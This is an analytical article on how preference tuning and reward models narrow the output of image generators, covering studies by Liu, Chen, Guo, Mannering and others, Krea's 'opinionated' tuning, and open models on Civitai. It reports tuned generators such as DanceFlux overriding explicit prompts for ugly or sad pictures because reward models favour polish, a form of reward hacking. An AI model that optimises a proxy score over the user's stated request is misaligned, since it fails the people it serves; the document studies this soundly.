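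DPO is a problem for versatility because votes do not fully control which pictures the model becomes more likely to produce. Collecting more votes for rough pictures would help, but would not guarantee that the model makes more of them.

### Guidance and distillation after tuning

Guidance makes pictures more alike, and tuning can build part of its effect into the weights. Lee and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning without guidance and found that unguided pictures soon came much closer to guided ones. Users can still turn guidance on after tuning to improve quality further, which probably narrows the output again.

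Distillation can then make the narrowing harder to undo, because a student model trained to imitate guided pictures gets little training on the kinds that guidance made rare. Krea distils guidance and the number of steps together, in an optional stage after reinforcement learning. At least one user seems to have found the resulting Turbo model too uniform, since *krea2 turbo sda*, a home-made LoRA for it, uses Krea's RAW model as a "diversity teacher". This is weak evidence about distillation, because the RAW and Turbo models may differ in more than that stage.

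### How much variety reinforcement learning removes

Liu and colleagues tuned two open generators with GRPO, which compares the scores of several pictures made for the same prompt. As the reward, they used scores from the PickScore model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also tested GRPO with a KL penalty and their own method, DRIFT.

| Generator and tuning | Reward | Vendi score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
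| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 0.27 | 79.0 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 36.9 | 0.20 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 43.7 | 0.29 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 44.9 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, untuned | 0.17 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 39.1 | 0.08 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 44.0 | 0.17 |

Plain GRPO halved both generators' Vendi scores, which measure the diversity of their output. The KL penalty restored only a little of that diversity, at least at the strength tested.

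DRIFT makes three changes. It trains on groups of similar pictures, leaving out those with extreme rewards. It adds random noise to the encoded prompt during training. It also gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group. DRIFT achieved a much higher reward than GRPO, with more variety, but its Vendi score still ended about 40% below that of the untuned model. Liu and colleagues say the method reduces collapse but is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

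The recall figures make the loss from tuning look worse than it is. The untuned models score exactly 1, which implies that their own pictures served as the reference set. A recall of 0.07 therefore means that the tuned model no longer covers most of what the base model made. That includes legitimate styles, but also the melted faces and muddled scenes that tuning is meant to remove, and recall does not distinguish between these losses.

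Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing whether a tuned model can still produce different styles when prompted for them. They wrote 3,200 prompts with explicit requests, 800 each for people's identities, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones. They tuned FLUX.1-dev by four methods, with one set of runs using only the reward model HPS-v2.1 and the other adding CLIP as a second reward for matching the prompt. Higher scores in the table mean more variety across the requested styles or tones.

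| Tuning method | Styles, HPS only | Styles, HPS and CLIP | Tones, HPS only | Tones, HPS and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.259 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.168 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.352 | 0.402 |
| D²-Align (Chen and colleagues) | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.412 | 0.418 |

Tuning with Flow-GRPO on the HPS reward alone cut the style score by three quarters. In the published examples, models tuned with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO produced much the same look when the prompt asked for "low key" (mostly dark) or "black and white" pictures. So tuning can suppress a style even when the prompt asks for it and the reward model receives that prompt. Chen and colleagues show why with a picture that was meant to be minimalist but came out oily and over-rendered. The reward model gave it a high score, although a person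 would mark it down for missing the style.

Adding CLIP tripled Flow-GRPO's style score and improved the range of tones for every method, but DanceGRPO's style score fell further. Neither GRPO method got back to the level of the untuned model.

Tuning did not always narrow the output. SRPO and D²-Align both produced a wider range of styles than untuned FLUX.1-dev. D²-Align corrects the reward instead of limiting how strongly training optimizes it. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers the reward model's score for a glossy picture, so they trained a correction to the encoded prompt that has a similar effect. They designed both D²-Align and the benchmark on which it came first, which is a reason for caution about that ranking. SRPO is a competing method, so its result is better evidence that preference tuning is compatible with a wide range of styles.

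### Changing the penalty

The usual penalty, the KL divergence from the original model, is weak against the loss of a whole style. It averages over the pictures the tuned model makes, so pictures the model has stopped making add almost nothing to it. If rough pictures fall from 40% of the output to 0.1%, the KL divergence is about 0.50, and if they vanish completely, it rises only to 0.51. A large enough reward outweighs a penalty of that size.

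The forward KL divergence averages over the base model's pictures instead. It is 2.1 when rough pictures fall to 0.1% of the output, and infinite when the tuned model can no longer produce them. In theory, a developer who wants to keep every style should prefer this measure. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a compromise between the forward and reverse versions.

Sun and colleagues tried seven penalties on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a preference-tuning method related to DPO, using 400 test prompts. The table below shows some of their results. PickScore measures human preference, and higher is better. The other two columns show how similar the pictures are in CLIP's embeddings and their perceptual distance, measured by LPIPS.

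| Penalty | PickScore | CLIP similarity (lower is more varied) | LPIPS distance (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 20.91 | 0.799 | 0.631 |
| Standard KL | 21.62 | 0.846 | 0.609 |
| Forward KL | 21.55 | 0.844 | 0.620 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 21.64 | 0.847 | 0.620 |

Sun and colleagues recommend the Jensen–Shannon penalty as the best trade-off, because it scored highest on all four of their measures of human preference and matched or beat standard KL on most measures of diversity. But its pictures were slightly more alike in CLIP's embeddings than those from any other penalty. The differences between penalties were small compared with the difference between tuned and untuned models, and forward KL's theoretical advantage hardly appeared in the results.

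The study's findings on variety also depend on how it is measured. Every tuned model made pictures that were more alike in CLIP's embeddings but differed more from pixel to pixel. Sun and colleagues interpret this as less variety in the main subject combined with richer detail. Extra detail would not count as variety for someone looking for a different kind of picture.

### One vivid picture and a world of vivid pictures

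Some users of image generators argue that developers ask the wrong question when they collect votes for preference tuning. People who compare two pictures tend to pick the brighter, more colourful and more detailed one, just as shoppers favour the brightest television on a wall of screens, but they may not want every picture to look like that. Developers would need to ask which range of pictures people prefer, but they ask about individual pictures.

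Reward tuning maximises the average score of individual pictures, so the hundredth vivid picture scores as high as the first, even if viewers have grown tired of them. Only the penalty for departing from the base model keeps the tuned model from converging on such pictures, and it does this by preserving the base model's mixture of styles, which may not be the mixture people want.

However, a mild majority preference makes the output nearly uniform only when the developer optimises hard for it, which means using a low β. Suppose vivid pictures win 60% of comparisons with muted ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a base model makes vivid and muted pictures equally often, tuning it at β = 1 gives 60% vivid pictures, the same as their share of the votes. The figure rises to 69% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.1.

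The argument also relies on the assumption that the look of tuned models reflects what people choose in single comparisons. The *Emu* results are consistent with this but do not separate the effect of colour from that of better lighting or composition. Chen and colleagues' experiments point to errors in the reward model as the cause of some of the gloss. Flow-GRPO raised the HPS score of FLUX.1-dev from 0.310 to 0.367 but lowered its score from a separate aesthetic predictor from 6.417 to 5.888. D²-Align, which had the most varied output, also won most often in their study with human judges, so people reject this gloss even when they see one picture at a time.

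Asking about single pictures more carefully would fix only that part of the problem, because some people who truly prefer the vivid picture in each pair would still be bored by a hundred vivid pictures. A direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would let people use a tuned and an untuned model for several weeks and then choose between them.

### The case for choosing one taste

Krea, by contrast, argued for deliberate collapse when it released FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs in July 2025. It said that pretraining should cover as many styles as possible and that tuning should then narrow the output towards a chosen look. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model*, a summary of Krea's argument, adds that pretraining should include bad pictures so that negative prompts have something to steer away from. The tuning needed fewer than a million carefully chosen examples.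 Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* also describes the collapse as intentional.

On this view, developers go wrong by averaging many people's tastes. The result is the "AI look" of smooth skin, blurred backgrounds, simple symmetrical compositions and oversaturated colour, which doesn't match any particular person's request. Krea also criticised widely used scoring models for giving higher scores to portraits of women, soft focus and bright images.

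Suppose one user rates grainy night photographs 9 and pale ink drawings 2, another does the reverse, and both rate a pleasant, softly lit scene 6. Each of the two strong styles averages 5.5, while the softly lit compromise averages 6. If the base model makes all three equally often, tuning on the average rating at β = 0.1 raises the compromise to 99% of the output. If both users had rated the compromise 5, it would have almost vanished, and the two strong styles would have split the output. Averaging leads to blandness when most people find the compromise acceptable, which is plausible for pictures but not inevitable.

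Tuning to one taste avoids the compromise, but it doesn't make a model versatile. A model tuned for the first user would produce images that user rates 9 and the second user rates 2. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the released model "opinionated" and also promises "diverse, visually interesting images". Both can be true only if "diverse" means different from what other generators make, or if the chosen taste is broad. The announcement reports that people liked the model as much as the closed FLUX1.1 [pro], but it gives no measurement of variety.

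The approach also needs a flexible base model to start from. Krea reports that its results would not have been feasible without the one Black Forest Labs supplied, which was made for further tuning. A developer who receives only a polished model has less range to choose from. An opinionated model also serves the public well only if people with other tastes can find other models.

Krea's later work only partly followed this view. AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2* (2026), based on a talk by Sangwu Lee of Krea, presents stylistic diversity as a central goal, for users who do not yet know what picture they want. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned separate versions of Krea 2 for different visual domains, then merged them into one general model. Merging helped less in the later stages because improvements to the separate versions began to conflict, the difficulty Krea had described in 2025. The last stage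 of training still relied mainly on a general aesthetic reward, though Krea combined it with separate rewards for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding malformed bodies.

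## What models do when asked for an ugly picture

Preference tuning makes polished pictures more common when the prompt leaves the style open, as developers intend. If it also stops a model from making an ugly picture when someone asks for one, the model is failing to follow the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that tuning can suppress dark or black-and-white pictures even when the prompt asks for them, but many people find such pictures attractive. The main test with deliberately ugly images is in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), who presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026).

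### Three hundred requests for bad pictures

Guo and colleagues took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had a language model rewrite each one as a request for a picture with two to four traits that people normally mark down. The language model drew these traits from the descriptions of bad pictures in the rating guidelines of VisionReward, a reward model that scores qualities such as clarity, colour, lighting, emotion and realism separately. One rewritten prompt was for a blurry, noisy, flat picture of a pizza, and another was for a dim, oppressive scene of loneliness.

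Ten generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Several were versions of the same model:

- FLUX.1-dev appeared beside three relatives. ByteDance tuned DanceFlux on HPSv2.1 for general appeal and on CLIP for matching the prompt. PrefFlux was tuned for complex instructions. FLUX.1 Krea started from a rawer FLUX model and follows one team's taste.
- SDXL appeared beside Playground 2.5, a version tuned heavily for beauty.
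- Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium appeared beside one version tuned on GenEval for following instructions and another tuned on PickScore for human preference.
- Nano Banana, a closed-source model from Google, appeared on its own.

A large model that takes images as input then judged which of the two pictures better fitted the rewritten prompt. A generator succeeded if this judge chose the picture made for that prompt, and failed if the judge chose the ordinary picture or found no difference. To check the judge, 18 people rated 40 examples between them. Their agreement with it had a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guo and colleagues left out pictures that might upset the raters, so nobody checked the judge on the bleakest images.

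They also used HPSv3 and other reward models, with the original caption, to score both pictures' quality by ordinary standards. A large drop in this score is a good result, because the user had asked for a picture that most people would rate badly.

### What the generators made

The first two columns of figures give average HPSv3 scores. The last column gives the change in the requested traits, as measured by a separate program trained on VisionReward's ratings.

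| Generator | Ordinary prompt | Ugly prompt | Change on requested traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | −1.09 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | −0.67 |
| PrefFlux | 13.0 | 10.2 | −1.03 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | −1.30 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | −1.14 |
| Playground 2.5 | 11.3 | 7.1 | −1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | −1.31 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | −1.26 |
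| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | −1.12 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | −3.26 |

DanceFlux's pictures changed least in response to ugly prompts. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the ugly prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. Its pictures for ugly prompts scored higher than the ordinary pictures of seven of the other nine generators. In the published examples, DanceFlux produced glossy, saturated images from prompts for blur, deep shadow or melted shapes. Its tuning had included a reward for matching the prompt, so such a reward is not always enough to keep a model following its prompts.

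Nano Banana's pictures changed the most when the prompt asked for ugliness, by more than nine points on HPSv3. Its ordinary pictures scored about as well as FLUX.1-dev's on that measure and ranked second to DanceFlux's on the VisionReward traits. A model can therefore make attractive pictures by default and still make ugly ones on request.

The experiment cannot show how Google achieved this. Nano Banana may have had less preference tuning than DanceFlux, a better reward model, or better language understanding. Guo and colleagues repeated any request for which Nano Banana returned no picture, so the figures leave out refusals.

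### Whether tuning causes the failures

The best evidence about tuning comes from comparing versions of the same model. When asked for an ugly picture, DanceFlux, a tuned version of FLUX.1-dev, changed its output less than the original on every measure. The PickScore version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also changed its output less than the original. Most of the paired tests gave p-values below 0.00001, so chance is very unlikely to explain the differences.

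Playground 2.5 is a less clear case. It changed its pictures slightly more than SDXL did, but they still ended up more attractive than SDXL's. Guo and colleagues reasonably point out that SDXL's ordinary pictures are poor to begin with, which leaves them less room to get worse. SDXL's low final score is therefore weak evidence that it followed the request for an ugly picture. For one of the tuned models, the test found no significant fall in the success rate (p = 0.57). Because the test could detect only a fall, a value that high suggests that the tuned model succeeded about as often as its base.

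The FLUX comparison also lacks an untuned starting point. Guo and colleagues think FLUX.1-dev had probably already been tuned for looks, in which case DanceFlux shows the effect of extra tuning. FLUX.1 Krea did best in the family even though its developers had tuned it for taste. This could be because they started from a rawer model, tuned it more lightly, or chose one particular taste over an average one.

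Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval to follow prompts more closely made little difference. The tuned model was slightly better than the original on some measures and slightly worse on others, probably because GenEval tests things like the number and position of objects, and none of its prompts request bad lighting.

Some of these measures come from the reward models that Guo and colleagues criticise, but they are still useful here. Their complaint about HPSv3 is that it rewards polish whatever the prompt says, so its score can be used to gauge polish. A model error lowers the score too, however, so a fall does not prove that the picture became ugly in the way the user wanted. The judge's verdicts help with this, as does a check with BLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and has had no preference tuning. DanceFlux also had the lowest BLIP score, at 0.81 against 0.89 to 0.96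 for the others.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that strong tuning for general appeal can make a model override an explicit request, but it does not show that all preference tuning does so.

### How reward models score a requested ugly picture

Guo and colleagues also tested the reward models. They gave each one the ugly prompt and both pictures, and counted the model as correct if it scored the better-fitting picture higher. The large judge model determined which picture fit better, and the researchers removed ties.

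| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (no preference tuning) | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L (no preference tuning) | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat (a general language model) | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Several of the reward models started out as CLIP or BLIP, so they could recognise the right picture before their developers trained them on human preferences. The HPS series got worse with each version. HPSv3, whose developers dropped many of the pairs that annotators disagreed about, did worse than guessing.

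The published figures imply that the picture made for the ugly prompt was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, so a program that always chose that picture would have done about as well as CLIP-L. The test is therefore better evidence that HPSv3 favours polished pictures than that CLIP-L understands ugliness.

PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat on the test, but the generator tuned on PickScore still became worse at following prompts. This may be because the test pairs were easy to tell apart. During tuning, a reward model has to rank many pictures that all follow the prompt to some extent, so a slight preference for polished ones can decide the order.

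Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found the same conflict with a much simpler prompt, "a photo of an unattractive face". They left the generator's weights unchanged and adjusted the starting noise over 20 steps to raise the picture's score from the reward model HPSv2.1, which also received the prompt. A separate program estimated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 1. Over 5,000 pictures from the generator PixArt-α, the average rose from 0.15 to 0.87. PixArt-α had followed the prompt until the adjustments pushed it towards attractive faces. With the generator SDXL-Turbo, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

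The bias seems to begin with the people who vote. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated although half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real faces they found attractive above the other real ones, even when asked to judge image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

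### Anger, rough photographs and paintings

Guo and colleagues tested emotion separately by editing the same face to look happy, sad, angry or afraid. In the published example, HPSv3 scored the happy version 14.6 and the frightened one 10.6. When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version above the happy one only 19% of the time. It was right 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP was right 96% of the time for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness. DanceFlux tended to produce neutral or happy faces when the prompt asked for a negative emotion.

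A related test used prompts for pictures criticising war, pollution, censorship and inequality. DanceFlux made polished pictures that lost much of the criticism, while FLUX.1 Krea kept it. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs the researchers counted.

Guo and colleagues also tested pictures made by people. They report that 2,928 deliberately rough photographs, such as ghostly or heavily blurred scenes, ranked below the output of many AI models on HPSv3. About 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset of rated artworks, also scored badly. Some reward models scored them below pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL-E mini, two early generators with obvious flaws. Conventionally attractive pictures score around 15 on HPSv3, but Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.2. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.7, although the prompt named its style, Fauvism.

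Reward models are trained mostly on photographs and AI-generated pictures, so these scores may be low partly because the training data includes few paintings. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause does not matter, because a low reward still steers generators away from the style.

That reply overlooks that tuning compares pictures made for the same prompt. A low score for Fauvism does no harm if every picture made for a Fauvist prompt scores equally low, but it does if a smoother, less Fauvist picture outscores a faithful one. The tests on emotion compare pictures made for a single prompt, so they are better evidence of what tuning would suppress than the scores of famous paintings are.

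### Asking for ugly people

In *Draw an Ugly Person*, Kwon, Yun and colleagues (2025) studied what kind of person image generators draw when prompted for ugliness. They asked ChatGPT twelve times for traits associated with "ugly" and kept the 13 most frequent. Many describe character, such as "arrogant", "cruel" and "selfish", but the list also includes "grotesque", "asymmetrical" and "decaying".

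In April 2025, researchers gave ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini three kinds of prompt. One asked for a person with a given characteristic, one for a person with the opposite quality, and one for a person with the characteristic "within the context of ugliness". They collected four pictures for each combination, for a total of 624.

The systems drew mostly white men for the unpleasant characteristics. Only 14 of the 208 people drawn for these words without any mention of ugliness appeared to be non-white. Mentioning ugliness made the people older. For "arrogant", it reduced the number of young adults from 11 to 3 out of 16 and raised the number of elderly people from 1 to 5. For the opposite qualities, the systems drew almost entirely young adults, with more women and more varied ethnicities.

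Kwon and colleagues suggest two causes. White men may be over-represented in the training data, or developers may have tuned the systems not to attach bad traits to minorities, so the systems attach them to white men instead. The study cannot test either explanation. The four researchers also classified the pictures themselves, and nobody rated how ugly the people were, so the results do not measure how well the models followed the prompt. They do suggest that a model can respond to the word "ugly" and still produce only a narrow range of people, which a success rate would not show.

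Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, measured whether image generators followed their prompts. They wrote 1,496 prompts describing a man, woman or non-binary person with a positive, neutral or negative trait, such as "bright" or "bloodshot" eyes. Two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, each made one picture from each prompt and another from a language model's longer description, for a total of 5,984 pictures. Sixty women and non-binary people living in the UK then rated 1,200 of them.

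The people in 86.5% of the pictures had lighter skin, and 74% looked young. About 22% of the pictures contained explicit content, although F-Lite's developers had trained it only on images they considered safe. Prompts with negative traits led to more sexualised pictures.

Dinkar and colleagues found that ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt did not differ significantly between positive, neutral and negative traits (p = 0.12), though the pattern varied somewhat with gender. They had expected the models to resist negative traits. The ones they tested were mild, including frizzy hair and a wide nose, so models might still resist stronger requests. The "erasing" in the paper's title describes what the models produce by default better than how they respond to requests.

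Other evidence also suggests that open models respond to such requests. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium and found that both models linked attractive faces with positive traits. The newer model produced a narrower range of ages. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) ran three automatic measures of attractiveness on these faces, and all three clearly separated faces made for "attractive" prompts from those made for "unattractive" prompts.

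### Pleasing defaults in newer generators

Alvero and colleagues mainly studied prompts that don't mention looks. They tested 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, with prompts that gave only a person's ethnicity or nationality, sex and occupation. They had 550 American adults rate a sample of the faces from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

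The gap barely shrank between two recent OpenAI models, from 2.06 points for GPT Image 1.5 to 1.81 for GPT Image 2, and it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney. New generators still default strongly to pleasing images, at least for faces.

Nano Banana's results with the 300 prompts show that a model can have this habit without overriding requests. There is much less evidence about newer systems. Mannering and colleagues asked GPT Image 2 to sharpen a blurred picture of an attractive face into an unattractive one, and it did so without visible errors. Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-Image handles both conventional and ugly pictures very well. Neither result includes a success rate, and none of these studies repeated the 300-prompt test on a generator released in 2026.

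### The ethical argument

Guo and colleagues argue that overriding a request for an ugly picture is wrong as well as inconvenient. They hold that a user's stated aim outranks average taste, because the user is a real person with a purpose and the average viewer is a statistical abstraction. They compare a model that overrides such requests to a sorting machine that throws away sour pineapples even when the customer has ordered one. They also cite the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who held that art must use ugliness to denounce the world that produces it.

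This premise is convincing when the request is explicit but less helpful when the request is vague. Someone who asks for "a gritty portrait" may want dramatic lighting and visible pores, or a bad photograph, and average taste is a reasonable guide to which is more likely.

The argument also depends on the factual claim that models override requests for ugly images. DanceFlux does this, and the PickScore version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium does it to a lesser degree, but Nano Banana does not.

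When a model overrides requests, users can end up adapting to the model when it should adapt to them. Guo and colleagues call this "reversed alignment" and describe a private loop and a public one. In private, a user who asks for blur or grief keeps getting something glossy, concludes that good output looks like this, and changes what they ask for. In public, polished pictures fill people's feeds until viewers regard that look as normal. Their votes then help tune the next model, which becomes more polished still.

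Both loops are plausible, but no experiment here followed users or voters over time. The closest evidence is a 570-person hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues. People who had seen profiles with very attractive AI-generated faces later advanced 72.5% of a set of real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% of the same candidates for people who had seen ordinary photographs. Generated pictures can affect how people judge what they see next. However, the experiment lasted a single session, used faces chosen for their attractiveness and measured judgments of job applicants, which are very different from taste in art.

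The private loop also depends on users staying with a model that doesn't produce what they ask for. Guo and colleagues themselves write that an image editor without a blur setting would lose a significant competitive advantage. If so, some dissatisfied users will leave before they adapt.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a simplified measure of a value, often a number, replaces the richer value itself. A developer starts out wanting beautiful or moving pictures, adopts a reward score as a stand-in, and ends up wanting pictures that score well. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, for example, an oily gloss scored well even though people disliked it.

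Value capture is a risk of using scores carelessly, but it is not inevitable. A developer can combine several scores, look at the pictures and stop when they get worse, as Krea did in part. Still, no combination of scores is likely to cover everything people value in pictures, and a developer who looks only at the scores will not notice what is missing.

*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* argues that new art movements have typically begun with rejection by the taste of their time, and that a model tuned to current taste therefore suppresses the pictures that could start one. It calls this the Salon Effect. Even if the history is right, most rejected pictures never start a movement, so the argument supports keeping unpopular styles available but not favouring them. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, likewise argues that people should not want AI to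 be fully aligned with human aesthetic values.

### Replies to the argument

Attractive pictures are the right default, since a user who types "a dog" has given no sign of wanting a bad photograph. A broader argument for favoring them is that most users want attractive pictures and a developer should serve the majority. Guo and colleagues call this majoritarianism and say that the minority should not have to give up its needs.

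The majority's preference is a much weaker reason to override a user who types "a blurry, badly lit dog". Giving that user the blurry dog takes nothing from the others if one model can produce attractive images by default and ugly ones on request, as Nano Banana can. A developer that could not achieve both would have to choose between a better default for many people and more control for a few. Guo and colleagues put obedience first even then, but their experiments cannot settle whether that is the right choice.

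Another reply is that the prompts ask for technical flaws, which a good model is right to avoid. Guo and colleagues answer that only one of the traits they used, lack of clarity, is arguably a flaw, and that photographers use even blur to suggest motion or emotion. They probably understate the overlap between the traits and technical flaws, because unrealistic detail and badly matched objects also look like model errors. But a feature the user asked for is not an error. The overlap matters more for training, since a developer who rewards unrealistic detail on request has to keep it out of other pictures.

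Developers can also argue that they are responsible for what their systems produce and are entitled to decline to make pictures they find distressing or embarrassing. Guo and colleagues accept limits on content that harms or targets people. They object when developers apply the same limits to grief, decay or political criticism, contending that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the user's interests.

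Guo and colleagues offer no evidence about motives, and their results can be explained without a bad one. DanceFlux would be expected to produce cheerful faces after training on a score that favours them, whether or not anyone at ByteDance wanted fewer sad pictures. A company may also legitimately offer a generator with a narrow style if it tells customers what they are getting. "Aesthetic authoritarianism", their name for the practice, is too strong a term while dissatisfied users can switch to a generator that does what the prompt asks. It would be more accurate if a few companies with similar tastes supplied most of the world's generated pictures.

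## One central model compared with an open family of models

A user whose generator overrides a request for an ugly picture can try another generator. Whether this works depends on how much the available generators differ, how easily the user can find the right one, and what running it requires.

### Counting one model or many

People often compare the range of one central model with the combined range of thousands of open models, though no user tries more than a small fraction of them.

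Suppose there are 100 styles. A central model covers 70 of them. Ten open models cover only 40 each, but 90 together. All ten cover the 25 most common styles. Of the other 65 they cover, 20 are each available from three models and 45 from two. The table shows how many styles a user can expect to have after downloading open models at random.

| Open models downloaded | Styles available on average |
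|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 63 |
| 4 | 72 |
| 10 | 90 |

The user needs four open models to exceed the central model's range. Someone who wants a style that only two of the ten offer will try 3.7 models on average to find it, or just one if a reliable catalogue lists what each model can do. If the ten models were near-copies, though, their combined range would stay close to 40 however many the user downloaded.

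### How open weights widen the range

Much of the work of modifying downloaded generators takes place on Civitai, the most active site for sharing open image models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) studied the bounties Civitai users offer for custom work and found that most were for LoRAs. The paper describes LoRAs as a way to steer models towards behaviour their developers did not intend.

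Some popular add-ons supply looks that tuned models tend to avoid. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) lists the 30 most downloaded add-ons as of January 2025. One of them, with 193,771 downloads, makes dark, high-contrast pictures, and another, with 165,889, imitates Chinese painting.

Training a new LoRA takes few images and little time. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that one for a real person's likeness can take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes. The technique is the same for a style, though a style may need more images.

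Running a model at home is also getting easier. In January 2026, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2-klein-4B, a fairly small generator with a permissive licence. *47 posts tagged “text-to-image”* (Willison, 2026) describes how the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo soon had an AI coding agent write a program that runs it without any other software.

### When a company withdraws a model

OpenAI shut down DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for programmers on 12 May 2026, as its *Deprecation Reminder* had announced. OpenAI removed DALL-E from ChatGPT on 30 August, according to Notebookcheck.

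Newer models are being retired faster. OpenAI released a version of gpt-image-2 in April 2026 and will shut it down in February 2027, less than ten months later. The company promises at least three months' notice before retiring an image model, compared with six for most of its other models, but may withdraw a model sooner for safety or legal reasons. Some customers can arrange to keep a model running longer, but ordinary users cannot.

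Some users regret these losses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Please stop using mediocre AI art in your posts* describes an unnamed model that Microsoft used in Bing Image Creator between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. The commenter says that it often made attractive pictures from very short prompts, with dramatic lighting and a tendency towards photorealism. DALL-E 3 made fewer errors and followed complex prompts better, but the commenter calls most of its pictures "tacky, aesthetically worthless kitsch".

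Users also disagreed about DALL-E 3 when OpenAI deprecated it. In *OpenAI is making a huge mistake by deprecating DALL-E-3*, a thread on the company's forum, one person argued that DALL-E 3 had imitated the way paint and light behave, while GPT Image 1.5 only applied a surface texture. Others replied with painterly pictures from the newer model. One participant missed pictures that DALL-E 3 apparently could not have made, since it never produced images of that size. Memories of a withdrawn model are therefore weak evidence about its range, but nobody can run the comparison that would settle the disagreement once the model is unavailable.

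A central provider can avoid such losses. Midjourney's *Legacy Features* still documents the settings for versions 1 to 5.2, which subscribers can apparently still use. It describes version 1 as "very abstract and painterly with low coherency", a look some people want. Midjourney has been less careful to preserve tools and test versions. Its "stop" setting, which ends generation early and leaves a softer, less detailed picture, works only in version 6 and earlier. According to Crosley's *AI Image Generation*, the trial version 8.0 has been unavailable since 24 July 2026.

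A company that publishes weights cannot withdraw them in this way. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and *What Lurks Within* (2025) found that it was still the most common starting point for LoRAs on Civitai.

### What people share on Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic collected data on everything they could reach on Civitai from late 2022 to January 2025. They found 9,948 complete models, 221,304 add-ons (mostly LoRAs or similar small files), and 40.6 million images.

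Creators on the site use tags to promote their files. They tagged 50% of the files "character", 32% "anime" and 29% "woman". Of the files tagged "woman", 21% were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those tagged "man".

The images became more sexual over time. The share that Civitai classified as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This category seems to include everything above the mildest of the site's five ratings, so a large part of it may be suggestive rather than explicit. Such classifiers also mistakenly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. In a sample of about 40,000 images, a program counted 6.2 women for every man and estimated the women's average age at 24 and the men's at 31.

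The most popular complete models also have much in common. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded ones with just "woman" and then just "man", using the same starting noise and settings. The women were mostly nude, and the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, from which most of the ten descend, showed the same bias more weakly. The test was small and used only minimal prompts, so it shows that the models have similar defaults, but not that they can produce the same range of images. Still, a user who downloads several popular models for variety may get much less of it than expected.

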